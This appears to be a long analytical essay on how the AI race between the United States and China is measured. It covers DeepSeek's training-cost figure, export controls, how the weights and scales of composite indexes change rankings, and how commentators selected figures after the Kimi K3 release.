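The V3 paper also contained the most misunderstood number in the debate over Chinese AI. DeepSeek added the later stages of training, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The figure is what the final training run would have cost someone who rented the chips. The paper stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excluded salaries and the cost of owning a cluster.

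Few people noticed the $5.6 million figure until DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Then many compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. *The US is winning the AI race*, from the American news outlet SAN, said the idea that more computing power leads to better models had been correct until R1 appeared.

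The comparison was wrong in several ways. It set the cost of one training run against the budgets of whole companies, which also pay for failed experiments and for serving customers. The figure was also for V3, the model DeepSeek trained further to make R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, again based on an assumed rental price for the chips. DeepSeek also had more resources than the figure suggested. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already spent about $180 million on two data centers. Only four other companies in China had as many chips.

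| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $0.3 million | Extra training that turned V3 into R1 |
| $5.6 million | V3's final training run, at an assumed rent |
| About $180 million | High-Flyer's two earlier data centers |
| About $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's estimate of total spending on servers |

SemiAnalysis published the $1.6 billion figure a few days after the crash. It assumed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that number, so the estimate is much less certain than the $5.6 million figure. The two figures don't conflict, because a company can own $1.6 billion worth of servers and use a small part of them for two months.

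A fairer comparison is with the final training run of an American model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was therefore perhaps five times cheaper, an impressive saving but far smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold one many people imagined. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he had reason to play down the difference.

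The two estimates of V3's training compute suggest that $5.6 million was a reasonable figure for what it covered, so the sceptics who dismissed it as a lie made the opposite mistake.

### Did export controls widen the gap?

Supporters of export controls expected them to hold back Chinese AI models as well as Chinese chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the reasoning. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 a frontier model could need millions. If China can't get that many chips, its models should fall further and further behind.

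A simple calculation shows what compute alone would predict. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, China will have today's American total after:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

With a ratio of seven and growth of 3.3-fold a year, the lag is about 20 months. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between labs, it is about 13 months. The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does, so controls would have to increase the ratio to put China further behind in time.

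Measured gaps between models have mostly been much shorter than 20 months, and they didn't widen steadily. The gap on Epoch AI's index peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and was about five months when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so the forecast was wrong over that period.

One explanation is that compute matters less than its supporters thought. DeepSeek's V3 is good evidence for this, because it beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's paper with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese policymakers and companies care more about efficiency and getting AI into use than about winning a race to build the most powerful system, so compute may matter less to the competition than Americans assume.

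Compute still matters when a lab has clever methods. DeepSeek published its methods, so a lab with ten times the chips could use them too and keep its advantage in compute. DeepSeek's founder, who was well placed to know what V3 needed, named the chip bans as his company's main problem.

The other explanation is that the controls do work, but slowly and with much of their effect hidden. They were weak at first. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, which computed about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Afterwards China still had access to the H20, smuggled chips and foreign clouds. In ChinaTalk's central estimate, about two thirds of China's compute at the end of 2025 came from legal imports, smuggling and foreign rental. The record since 2022 is therefore a test of controls with large gaps, and is weaker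 evidence of what strict controls would do. Distillation may also have kept Chinese models closer to American ones than China's own compute would have allowed.

This explanation fits the longer gaps that some analysts reported in autumn 2026. Ahmed linked the possible nine-month gap to export controls, China's still immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. However, those estimates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Saying that the effect is delayed could also excuse any failed forecast unless someone specifies how long the delay should be.

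The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027 and 2028. If compute is decisive and its effect has only been delayed, Chinese models should fall further behind as Huawei's output drops from 4% of Nvidia's towards 1% and American labs get better at blocking distillation. If the gap stays at five to seven months under those conditions, compute probably matters less than supporters of the controls believed. But if China really has 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents in foreign clouds by the end of 2027, a steady gap might only show that its labs got their compute abroad.

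## How components, units and weights decide an overall ranking

At the end of 2025 the United States had far more AI chips and private investment than China, while China had far more AI papers and patents. Deciding which country is ahead overall requires deciding how much each of these measures should count. The makers of a composite index do this by choosing several indicators, converting them to a common scale, giving each a weight and adding up the results. The first three steps require judgment, and a different choice at any of them can change which country ranks first.

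### An index with four indicators

The table below uses Epoch AI's figures for compute and Stanford HAI's for the other three indicators. The patent shares come from China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*, an article on the Stanford report. Papers, dollars and chips have no common unit, so the leading country scores 100 on each indicator and the other gets a proportional score:

score = country's value ÷ leader's value × 100

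| Indicator | United States | China | US score | China's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world's AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 41 | 100 |
| Share of world's AI patents, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 16 | 100 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 100 | 4 |
| Share of world's AI compute | 72% | 10% | 100 | 14 |

The overall score is a weighted average. Here are three sets of weights that a reasonable person might choose:

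| Purpose | Papers | Patents | Investment | Compute | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No view on what matters most | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 64 | 55 |
| Who produces more research and inventions? | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 57 | 64 |
| Who can train the next frontier model? | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 86 | 28 |

The weights in the first two rows differ by only five percentage points per indicator, yet the United States ranks first in one row and China in the other. The order flips when papers and patents together have more than about 56% of the weight. The right weight depends on what the index is for, so we can't determine from data whether 50% or 60% is correct.

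Choosing the components also sets the weights, though less visibly. Suppose we keep equal weights but add each country's share of AI citations, 20.6% for China and 12.6% for the United States. Both countries then score 64. Research now makes up three of the five indicators instead of two of the four, although we never decided that it matters more. Adding data centers and electricity instead pushes the result the other way.

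### Changing only the scale

Instead of giving each leader 100 points, we could score countries directly by their share of the world total. The United States received 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025 and China 3.6%. With the second set of weights, the one that favours research, the result is:

| Scale | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leader scores 100 | 57 | 64 |
| Share of world total | 37 | 30 |

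The two scales put different countries first, even though the data and weights are the same. The first gives 100 points to the leading country on each indicator, so China gets 100 for producing 18% of the world's papers and the United States gets 100 for having 72% of the compute. The second uses each country's share of the world total, so they get 18 and 72. On that scale, an indicator that one country dominates affects the overall ranking more than one where output is spread around the world.

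The first scale also hides how far ahead a leader is. If American investment doubled while China's stayed the same, the United States would still score 100 on investment and China's score would fall from about four to two. On the second scale, the many papers with no known country lower both countries' shares and make papers count for less in the total, a problem the first scale avoids because the missing papers cancel out.

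A third method multiplies the ratios between the countries, using the weights as exponents:

US ÷ China = 0.41^0.3 × 0.16^0.3 × 23^0.2 × 7.2^0.2 ≈ 1.2

This puts the United States about 20% ahead. The advantage of this method is that scale no longer matters, because multiplying both countries' figures by the same number leaves every ratio unchanged. The result still depends on the weights, and the method fails if a country's figure for any component is zero.

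### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The best-known composite is Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which ranks 36 countries. In the latest edition, from November 2025, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59 (Outlook Business, *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*). The scores use data through 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*). Stanford HAI planned another update by the end of 2026.

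The 2024 edition shows most clearly how the index works, because Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, published its formulas and default weights. It had 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. Each indicator runs from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

For most indicators the lowest value is close to zero, so this is almost the same as giving the leader 100 points. The tool averages the indicators within each pillar, then averages the pillars:

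| Pillar | Weight, 0–10 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 18.2% |
| Economy | 10 | 18.2% |
| Infrastructure | 8 | 14.5% |
| Policy and governance | 7 | 12.7% |
| Responsible AI | 6 | 10.9% |
| Public opinion | 6 | 10.9% |
| Education | 5 | 9.1% |
| Diversity | 3 | 5.5% |

Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool used the medians. Users can set their own weights with sliders. If a user gave weight only to papers and patents, China would rank first.

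These sensible-looking pillar weights produce some odd results for individual indicators. An indicator's share of the index is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the index. The only diversity indicator therefore gets that pillar's full 5.5%, while the 13 research and development indicators divide 18.2% among them, so each gets a small part.

| Indicator | Share of total |
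|---|---|
| Balance between women and men in AI talent | 5.5% |
| Whether the country has a national AI strategy | 4.9% |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | 4.3% |
| Internet speed | 3.1% |
| Private AI investment | 2.2% |
| Notable AI models | 1.7% |
| AI patents | 1.5% |

A government could therefore gain more by publishing a strategy document, which takes this indicator from 0 to 100, than by going from last to first in the number of notable models. The strategy counts three times as much as the models because its pillar contains fewer indicators, though probably nobody on the team thinks it is three times as important.

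Some of this is defensible, because Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country, which is much broader than building frontier models. The ranking becomes misleading when it is read as a measure of who is winning a technology race, a reading that Stanford HAI's *US Ahead In AI Innovation, Easily Surpassing China In Stanford’s New Ranking* invited.

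Several of the 2024 indicators also measured China badly. The education pillar counted only degree programmes taught in English. Supercomputers made up about 7.5% of the index, and the data came from the TOP500 list, which Chinese operators had largely stopped submitting to. When a country had no figure for an indicator, the tool gave it the median of all countries. In 2023 the United States had data for 98% of the indicators and China for 83%, a difference of six indicators. These were probably the five based on LinkedIn profiles and one based on online job advertisements. If so, about 15% of China's score came from medians instead of Chinese data, and this could have raised or lowered the score.

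### What a new edition does to a ranking

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI cut the indicators from 42 to 23 and merged those on education, workforce and diversity into a single talent pillar, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. The changes made the tool simpler but its scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Britain ranked third in the September 2024 paper with 31.89 points, while the third-place score a year later was 21.59.

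Stanford's September 2024 paper ranked India fifth for 2023, just behind the United Arab Emirates. By November the two had changed places, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). AI Spectrum India celebrated a rise from seventh to third in a year and credited it to India's growing talent pool, industry adoption and government support. The seventh place is probably India's 2023 rank recalculated with the new indicators, which would mean India ranked fifth, fourth and seventh for the same year in different versions. Only 1.1 points separated fourth place from sixth in the September paper, so a small revision could reorder those countries.

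Adding data to an index can also create trends. Fattorini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the United States overtook China in 2018 and then pulled further ahead. But 16 of the 42 indicators, including all those in the responsible AI and public opinion pillars, had no data for any country in 2017. Data for most of them began in 2019 or 2020. Some of the growth in the American lead may come from the added data, and the researchers advise caution about comparisons over time.

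A Chinese index also ranks the United States first but shows the opposite trend. The state-run Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China compiles it with Peking University, using 41 indicators for 46 countries. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49. The gap between them shrank from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025.

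| Index | US | China | Gap | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 data | 78.6 | 37.0 | 41.7 | Widening |
| Chinese state institute, 2025 data | 78.4 | 60.5 | 18.0 | Narrowing |

Each trend suits the country that published it. But the Chinese institute has put the United States first in all seven years of its index, which counts against the idea that it simply picked components to flatter China. Its agreement with Stanford on the order is some evidence for that order, although the two indexes probably share some data. The sizes of the gaps are much less informative, since a country with 60 points doesn't have 60% more AI strength than one with 37 on a different index.

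### Reporting the indicators separately

Researchers have long known that composite indexes are fragile. In 2010, Grupp and Schubert recalculated innovation indexes using different standard ways of setting weights, including equal weighting and principal component analysis, which derives weights from how the indicators vary together. The country rankings changed considerably, and an earlier study by Grupp and Mogee had found the same.

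The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, cited these findings when the Defense Department asked it for a way to judge countries' standing in a technology. Schmid, in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, reports four measures separately instead of combining them:

1. papers in the world's most-cited 10%
2. how densely a country's research organisations collaborate
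3. patents, adjusted for how many countries they were filed in
4. the number of organisations that publish or patent

Schmid argues that an average can hide useful information. If a country publishes excellent papers but files few patents, a composite score puts it in the middle. Separate figures show the gap, which suggests that the country struggles to turn research into products. However, separate figures may not produce an overall winner. In AI, the United States appeared to lead on three of the four measures, so an official who wants to name a single leader has to decide how to treat the fourth.

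Reporting each indicator separately removes the weights, but the choice of units still affects the results. RAND measures collaboration as the number of links between organisations divided by the number of possible links, which is n(n − 1) ÷ 2 for n organisations. Suppose every organisation works with ten others. A country with 100 organisations has 500 of 4,950 possible links, or about 10%, while a country with 1,000 has 5,000 of 499,500, or about 1%. The second country's organisations collaborate just as much, but it scores about a tenth as high because it has more of them.

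We can fully trust a ranking of two countries only if one leads on every component, because then no set of positive weights can reverse the order. Neither the United States nor China leads on every component of any broad list of indicators. An index maker can still report how often the order changes under many plausible sets of weights, which is more informative than a score with two decimal places.

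### Totals and per-person figures

Dividing by population again changes which countries lead. The patent figures below are from CIW. The other figures are Stanford HAI's totals divided by rough populations of 340 million, 1.41 billion and 52 million.

| | US | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Industrial robots installed per 10,000 people, 2024 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
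| Notable AI models per 10 million people, 2025 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Private AI investment per person, 2025 | $840 | $9 | $34 |

South Korea leads the world in AI patents per person. China has six times as many AI patents as the United States in total, but only 1.5 times as many per person. The American lead over China in investment grows from 23 to one in total to more than 90 to one per person.

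Whether totals or per-person figures are better depends on the question. Training a frontier model takes a certain number of chips regardless of the country's population, so totals matter for judging whether a country can do it. Per-person figures are better for judging how productive or well equipped a typical worker is. In the per-person version of Stanford's 2023 ranking, Luxembourg came first with 47.53 points, Singapore second and the United States third with 26.26. Luxembourg may well have a lot of AI activity for its size, but a country of fewer than a million people is very unlikely to train the world's best model.

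Ratios between two indicators need even more care. 刘 reports the Chinese institute's finding that leading Chinese models used compute 30.4% more efficiently than American ones. The institute measured efficiency as a model's score on an intelligence index divided by its training compute. But scores on such indexes usually rise much more slowly than compute. If one model scores 50 with 10 units of compute and another scores 60 with 100, the first counts as over eight times as efficient. Any country that trains smaller models will therefore tend to do well on this measure, whether or not its engineers are more skilled. A fairer test would compare the compute that each country's models need to reach the same score.

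### The 23-to-1 investment ratio

Many articles use private investment to show how far ahead the United States is. Stanford HAI's figures come from Quid, a data company, and cover financing such as venture capital for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few deals can dominate a year's total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September, more than Quid recorded for all of China that year.

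The figures leave out state money. China's government guidance funds, which invest for profit and to advance official priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI warns that the private figures therefore probably understate Chinese spending. On the American side, Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Different choices about what to include give very different ratios:

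| What the analyst counts | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| Private investment in AI, 2013–25 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 |
| The same, plus state money | $777.7 billion | $315.8 billion | 2.5 |

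The last row is rough because the state figures cover different years from the private ones, a guidance fund that buys shares isn't the same as an agency that pays for a contract, and some deals may be in both Chinese totals. It also covers money raised over more than a decade, while the 23-to-1 ratio covers one year, when American investment grew by 160%. Recent money is more relevant for judging who can build the most data centers in 2026.

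The figures also leave out what established companies spend from their own profits. When Google or Alibaba builds a data center, no investor buys a stake in a start-up, so Quid records nothing. Counting this spending would raise both countries' totals and add enormous sums to the American one. But it would probably lower the ratio of 23 to one, because China's AI industry depends more heavily on large existing companies. The American lead in compute is about seven to one by location. Since chips are among the main things that AI companies buy, this suggests that the gap in actual AI spending is well below 23 to one.

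### Dollars and roubles

Even complete spending records would need adjusting for differences in prices. Engineers earn less in China than in America, so a billion dollars hires more of them there. Advanced chips are no cheaper in China, and may cost more if buyers have to get them from smugglers. Converting Chinese spending to dollars at the exchange rate therefore understates how many engineers it hires, but not how many advanced chips it buys.

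American intelligence analysts faced this problem when they compared Soviet and American military spending. The Soviet Union published an implausibly low defence budget, so the CIA counted Soviet troops and weapons and estimated what they would have cost in the United States. By this method, Soviet defence activities in 1979 were about 50% larger than American ones. When the CIA priced both countries' forces in roubles instead, the Soviet lead was about 30%.

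A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the currency matters. Suppose that the two countries buy only soldiers and jets:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2 million | 4 million |
| Jets | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Price of a soldier | $20,000 | 2,000 roubles |
| Price of a jet | $10 million | 5 million roubles |

Now price both forces in each currency:

| | US force | Soviet force | Larger force |
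|---|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 40 + 60 = 100 billion | 80 + 30 = 110 billion | Soviet, by 10% |
| In roubles | 4 + 30 = 34 billion | 8 + 15 = 23 billion | American, by 48% |

Each country's military looks larger when valued at the other's prices. A jet costs as much as 500 soldiers in America and 2,500 in the Soviet Union, so the Soviet Union relies more on soldiers and the United States on jets. American prices make the huge Soviet army look expensive, and Soviet prices make the large American air force look expensive. Exchange rates can't resolve the disagreement, because each comparison uses only one currency. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two ratios, which makes the Soviet force about 86% as large as the American one, but this is a convention for choosing a value between them.

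In the CIA's actual figures the Soviet Union was ahead in both currencies, so the choice of currency changed the size of the gap but not the order. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the rouble comparison was still too favourable to the Soviet Union, because the United States had advanced weapons that Soviet factories couldn't make at any normal price, and a proper rouble price for them would have been extremely high. In the dollar comparison, the CIA valued Soviet conscripts at American military pay, so a pay rise for American soldiers increased the estimate of Soviet spending.

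The dollar figure reasonably estimated what it would cost America to copy the Soviet forces, but it was a poor measure of the burden on the Soviet economy or of which side would win a war. Similarly, pricing China's AI effort at American salaries estimates the cost of hiring the same staff in California, but it doesn't measure how good the resulting models are.

### Invention or use

An index maker also has to decide whether to measure who invents AI or who uses it. Most indicators in the four-part index above are about invention. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this emphasis overstates China's strength, because countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the whole economy over decades. His rankings put China far lower on diffusion than on innovation.

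Ding bases the argument on history. In the late nineteenth century, Germany and other European countries were ahead of the United States in much of science. But American firms, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, were quicker to adopt machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and the United States became the leading economic power. By contrast, the Soviet Union after the Second World War had many scientists and produced famous breakthroughs, but its factories were slow to adopt new methods. Ding also discusses Japan, which led in important parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s while the United States adopted computers more widely.

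These cases are a good argument against judging a country by its most impressive laboratories, but they are few, and Ding chose them knowing how they ended. Rich countries can also afford to adopt technology sooner, so wide adoption may partly be a result of economic strength. Diffusion indicators are usually rates per person or per firm, so a middle-income country with poor rural regions will rank low on them even if its large cities and exporting industries are very advanced.

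Recent evidence on AI in China is mixed. In McKinsey's surveys, which Stanford HAI uses, the share of organisations that use AI in at least one part of their business grew faster in Greater China than in North America:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater China | 48% | 75% | 88% |
| North America | 61% | 82% | 90% |

This counts against the idea that Chinese companies are slow to try AI. But the survey sets a low bar, which stops distinguishing between countries once almost every company meets it. A firm where one marketing employee uses a chatbot counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Greater China also includes Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the companies report their own use.

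Figures for the general population look worse for China. Microsoft's ranking for the second half of 2025 put the United States 24th with 28.3%. China wasn't in the top 30, so its rate must have been below the 26.5% of Costa Rica in 30th place. However, Microsoft relies heavily on data from its own products and adjusts for people those data don't cover, which is difficult in a country where most people use local apps.

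The American figure is uncertain too. Stanford HAI's headline finding that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years comes from a survey of American adults under 65, so the same report implies that either 28% or 53% of Americans use it, depending on who counts and which age groups they include. If a change of method can nearly double the US estimate, a difference of a few points between countries doesn't mean much.

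China's strongest numbers are in manufacturing. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 8.6 times as many as the United States and 54% of the world total, up from 21% in 2013. Robots have spread across many factories, but this isn't necessarily diffusion of AI, because the industry defines a robot as a reprogrammable machine that moves along at least three axes, and many such machines repeat fixed movements. China also has far more factories to put robots in. For humanoid robots, 刘 reports that China had 88.7% of world shipments in 2025, but shipments measure who makes the robots, and many of the buyers may be laboratories or customers abroad.

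Open-weight models are harder to place on either side. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads and in the number of new models developers have built from them, according to 刘, and the leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much to use. Cheap models that anyone can adapt should help AI spread within China. But the total also includes downloads in places like Brazil and California, so it measures worldwide use of Chinese technology rather than China's use of AI. It also misses most use of the best American models, which customers access through the developers' own services instead of downloading.

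This evidence weakens the claim that China is generally poor at adopting AI, at least for large firms and factories, but it doesn't refute Ding. His argument concerns productivity across the whole economy over decades, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Even in McKinsey's worldwide data, few companies were using AI agents widely in any part of their business by 2025. A better test would follow the same kinds of firms in both countries and measure how many tasks they hand over to AI and whether their output per worker rises.

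## How figures about a rival are chosen in policy debate

The makers of a composite index usually publish its components and weights, but people arguing about policy tend to cite one or two figures and seldom explain why they chose them. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, commentators used the same model to argue for less regulation, more immigration and a congressional investigation.

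### The week after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on Thursday, 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that day that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 worked. Nobody outside Moonshot could run the model independently until the company released the weights, which it planned to do on 27 July.

Within days, Axios was much more confident. *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the claim that America's commanding lead was gone. Its main evidence was that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's ranking for front-end code (code for the visible part of a website), finished above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking, and cost 40% less.

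These comparisons measure K3 against different models. K3 beat the newest American models at web pages, but the 40% saving was relative to Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had replaced as Anthropic's flagship in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for K3, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 was only about 10% cheaper than Sol. A technology specialist told DW that most customers wouldn't pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model, but even Opus 4.8 cost less than twice as much as K3.

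The coding result was real but narrow. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* lists K3 at 1,679 points and Fable 5 at 1,631. On Arena's usual scale, this 48-point lead means voters prefer K3's web page in about 57% of contests. The same article reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, cited the coding result as a warning about regulation. He wrote that bans on data centers and federal approval of new models were "how you lose the AI race" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). He also blamed American models' safety restrictions (Nusca, *What will the White House do about China’s new open weight AI models?*, 2026).

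TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks but added that immigration policy was scaring talent away. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate and pointed to a forecast that American cloud companies would spend about eight times as much as Chinese ones in 2027. Axios had mentioned smuggled chips and distillation.

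K3's place on a leaderboard would be the same under all of these explanations, so it can't be used to decide which is right. To test Sacks's explanation, someone would have to show that regulation had delayed particular American models, and by how long.

### Objections within days

The analyst scaling01 examined the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or handling very long documents. scaling01 concluded that K3 was comparable to the American frontier at coding, but that these results couldn't show it was better than Opus 4.8 or Sol overall.

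The risk consultancy RANE's note *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos model, which the public couldn't use. In *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Axios for announcing the end of the American lead on the basis of Arena alone. Axios had also cited price, but a low price doesn't show that a model is capable.

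Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Moonshot's K3 came out one week after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5. But those intervals would equal the gap only if K3 had matched the two models overall, and Moonshot itself said it hadn't.

On 23 July the British and American testing institutes published their assessment of K3's hacking ability, and news reports emphasised opposite results. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) focused on how far K3 trailed, while TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with its one success in ten attempts. Both points were accurate, but the South China Morning Post, which published Shen's article, gave K3 an "overall score" of 32.2% that was in fact its result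 on ExploitBench, which covers only one kind of hacking.

| Who | Measure cited | Conclusion | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Arena rankings and price | The American lead is gone | Hard mathematics, hacking |
| David Sacks | First place in front-end code, high scores elsewhere | Regulation could lose the race | Evidence that regulation was the cause |
| Gary Marcus | Planned cloud spending | Congress should investigate | What the money buys |
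| UK AISI and CAISI | Two hacking tests | K3 is well below the best US models | Every other ability |

### The fall in chip shares

Many people also treated the stock market as a measure of K3's importance. On Friday morning, Bloomberg's *US stocks plunge as concerns of ‘DeepSeek 2.0’ hit chipmakers* (Leon and Stamm) said Moonshot had triggered the sell-off in chipmakers. That day, Reuters' *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* (Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf) listed Moonshot alongside profit-taking, doubts about AI spending and investors who had borrowed too much.

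The timing supports the longer list. The main index of American-listed chip stocks lost about 10% in the week of K3's release and ended that Friday just over 20% below its June peak, so it must have fallen about 11% before that week. Axios' *Why AI and semiconductor stocks stumbled* (2026) had reported a 6.3% drop on 1 July alone. Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day K3 came out, but Bloomberg reported the same day that Google's next flagship model was months late. K3 probably made the week worse, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how far China had advanced.

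### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% and 3%

A week after K3's release, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by a record-low 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. As a June figure, it didn't include K3. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gave the month, but put the 6% next to a comment about Kimi and an account of the market's reaction to K3, so a hurried reader could easily think the figure included K3.

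In October the figure fell to 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. The benchmark behind both figures appears to be LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4:

(83.4 − 81.1) ÷ 83.4 = 2.8%

Percentage differences make more sense for LiveBench scores than for Arena ratings, because a LiveBench score of zero means that a model got nothing right. But a score 3% lower doesn't mean that a model is 3% less capable. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so someone could have used the same result to report that the Chinese model lost 14% more marks. Converting the 3% into a lag in months would also require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

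The Chinese site Guancha (观察者网) repeated most of this detail in its article on the October report, *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), which named LiveBench, gave both scores and mentioned that DeepSeek's model ranked sixth. It also included warnings from Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea that such rankings change and that China's AI industry might not be profitable until 2030. The article called American accusations of distillation groundless, a judgment that probably didn't come from Bloomberg.

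The state-owned China Daily kept the 3% and Lea's doubts about how long the American lead would last, but left out LiveBench, the sixth place and the warnings. Further down, it cited Stanford HAI's gap of 2.7%. The two figures are close only by coincidence, though a reader might take them for two measurements of the same gap. The 3% comes from questions that models answered in the autumn. The 2.7% is a gap in ratings based on votes about chatbots in March, divided by a rating with an arbitrary zero.

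China Daily also reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. This ranking measures use rather than ability, and it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Headlines in Western outlets also left out information. In the full headline of the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), China "closes the technology gap" with America, which could mean that China is narrowing the gap or has eliminated it. An expert quoted in the article called the gap "narrow and fragile", so it still existed. Semafor's headline *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) has the same ambiguity, but according to the article, the top American systems were still better.

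The number also entered the debate about export controls. *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites Bloomberg as saying that China's progress was leading people to question whether American export controls worked. Judging the controls by a gap in test scores requires an estimate of what the gap would have been without them.

### What each side counts

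Supporters of chip controls tend to cite compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese labs, argues for tighter controls and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It is vaguer about the models themselves, describing the American lead as "at least several months". It argues that closing the loopholes in the controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

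Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to a House committee in April, favours selective controls and worries that they speed up China's own chip industry. He cited a different chip figure: Chinese designs made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. This is compatible with Huawei's 4%, because Chinese companies can win a large share of their home market, where the controls keep out the best foreign chips, and still produce little compared with Nvidia. The 4% is more relevant to how much compute China will have, and the 41% to how quickly it is replacing American suppliers.

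People with an interest or a strong opinion can still present evidence for both sides. Chan was concerned about China's progress, but he also noted that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

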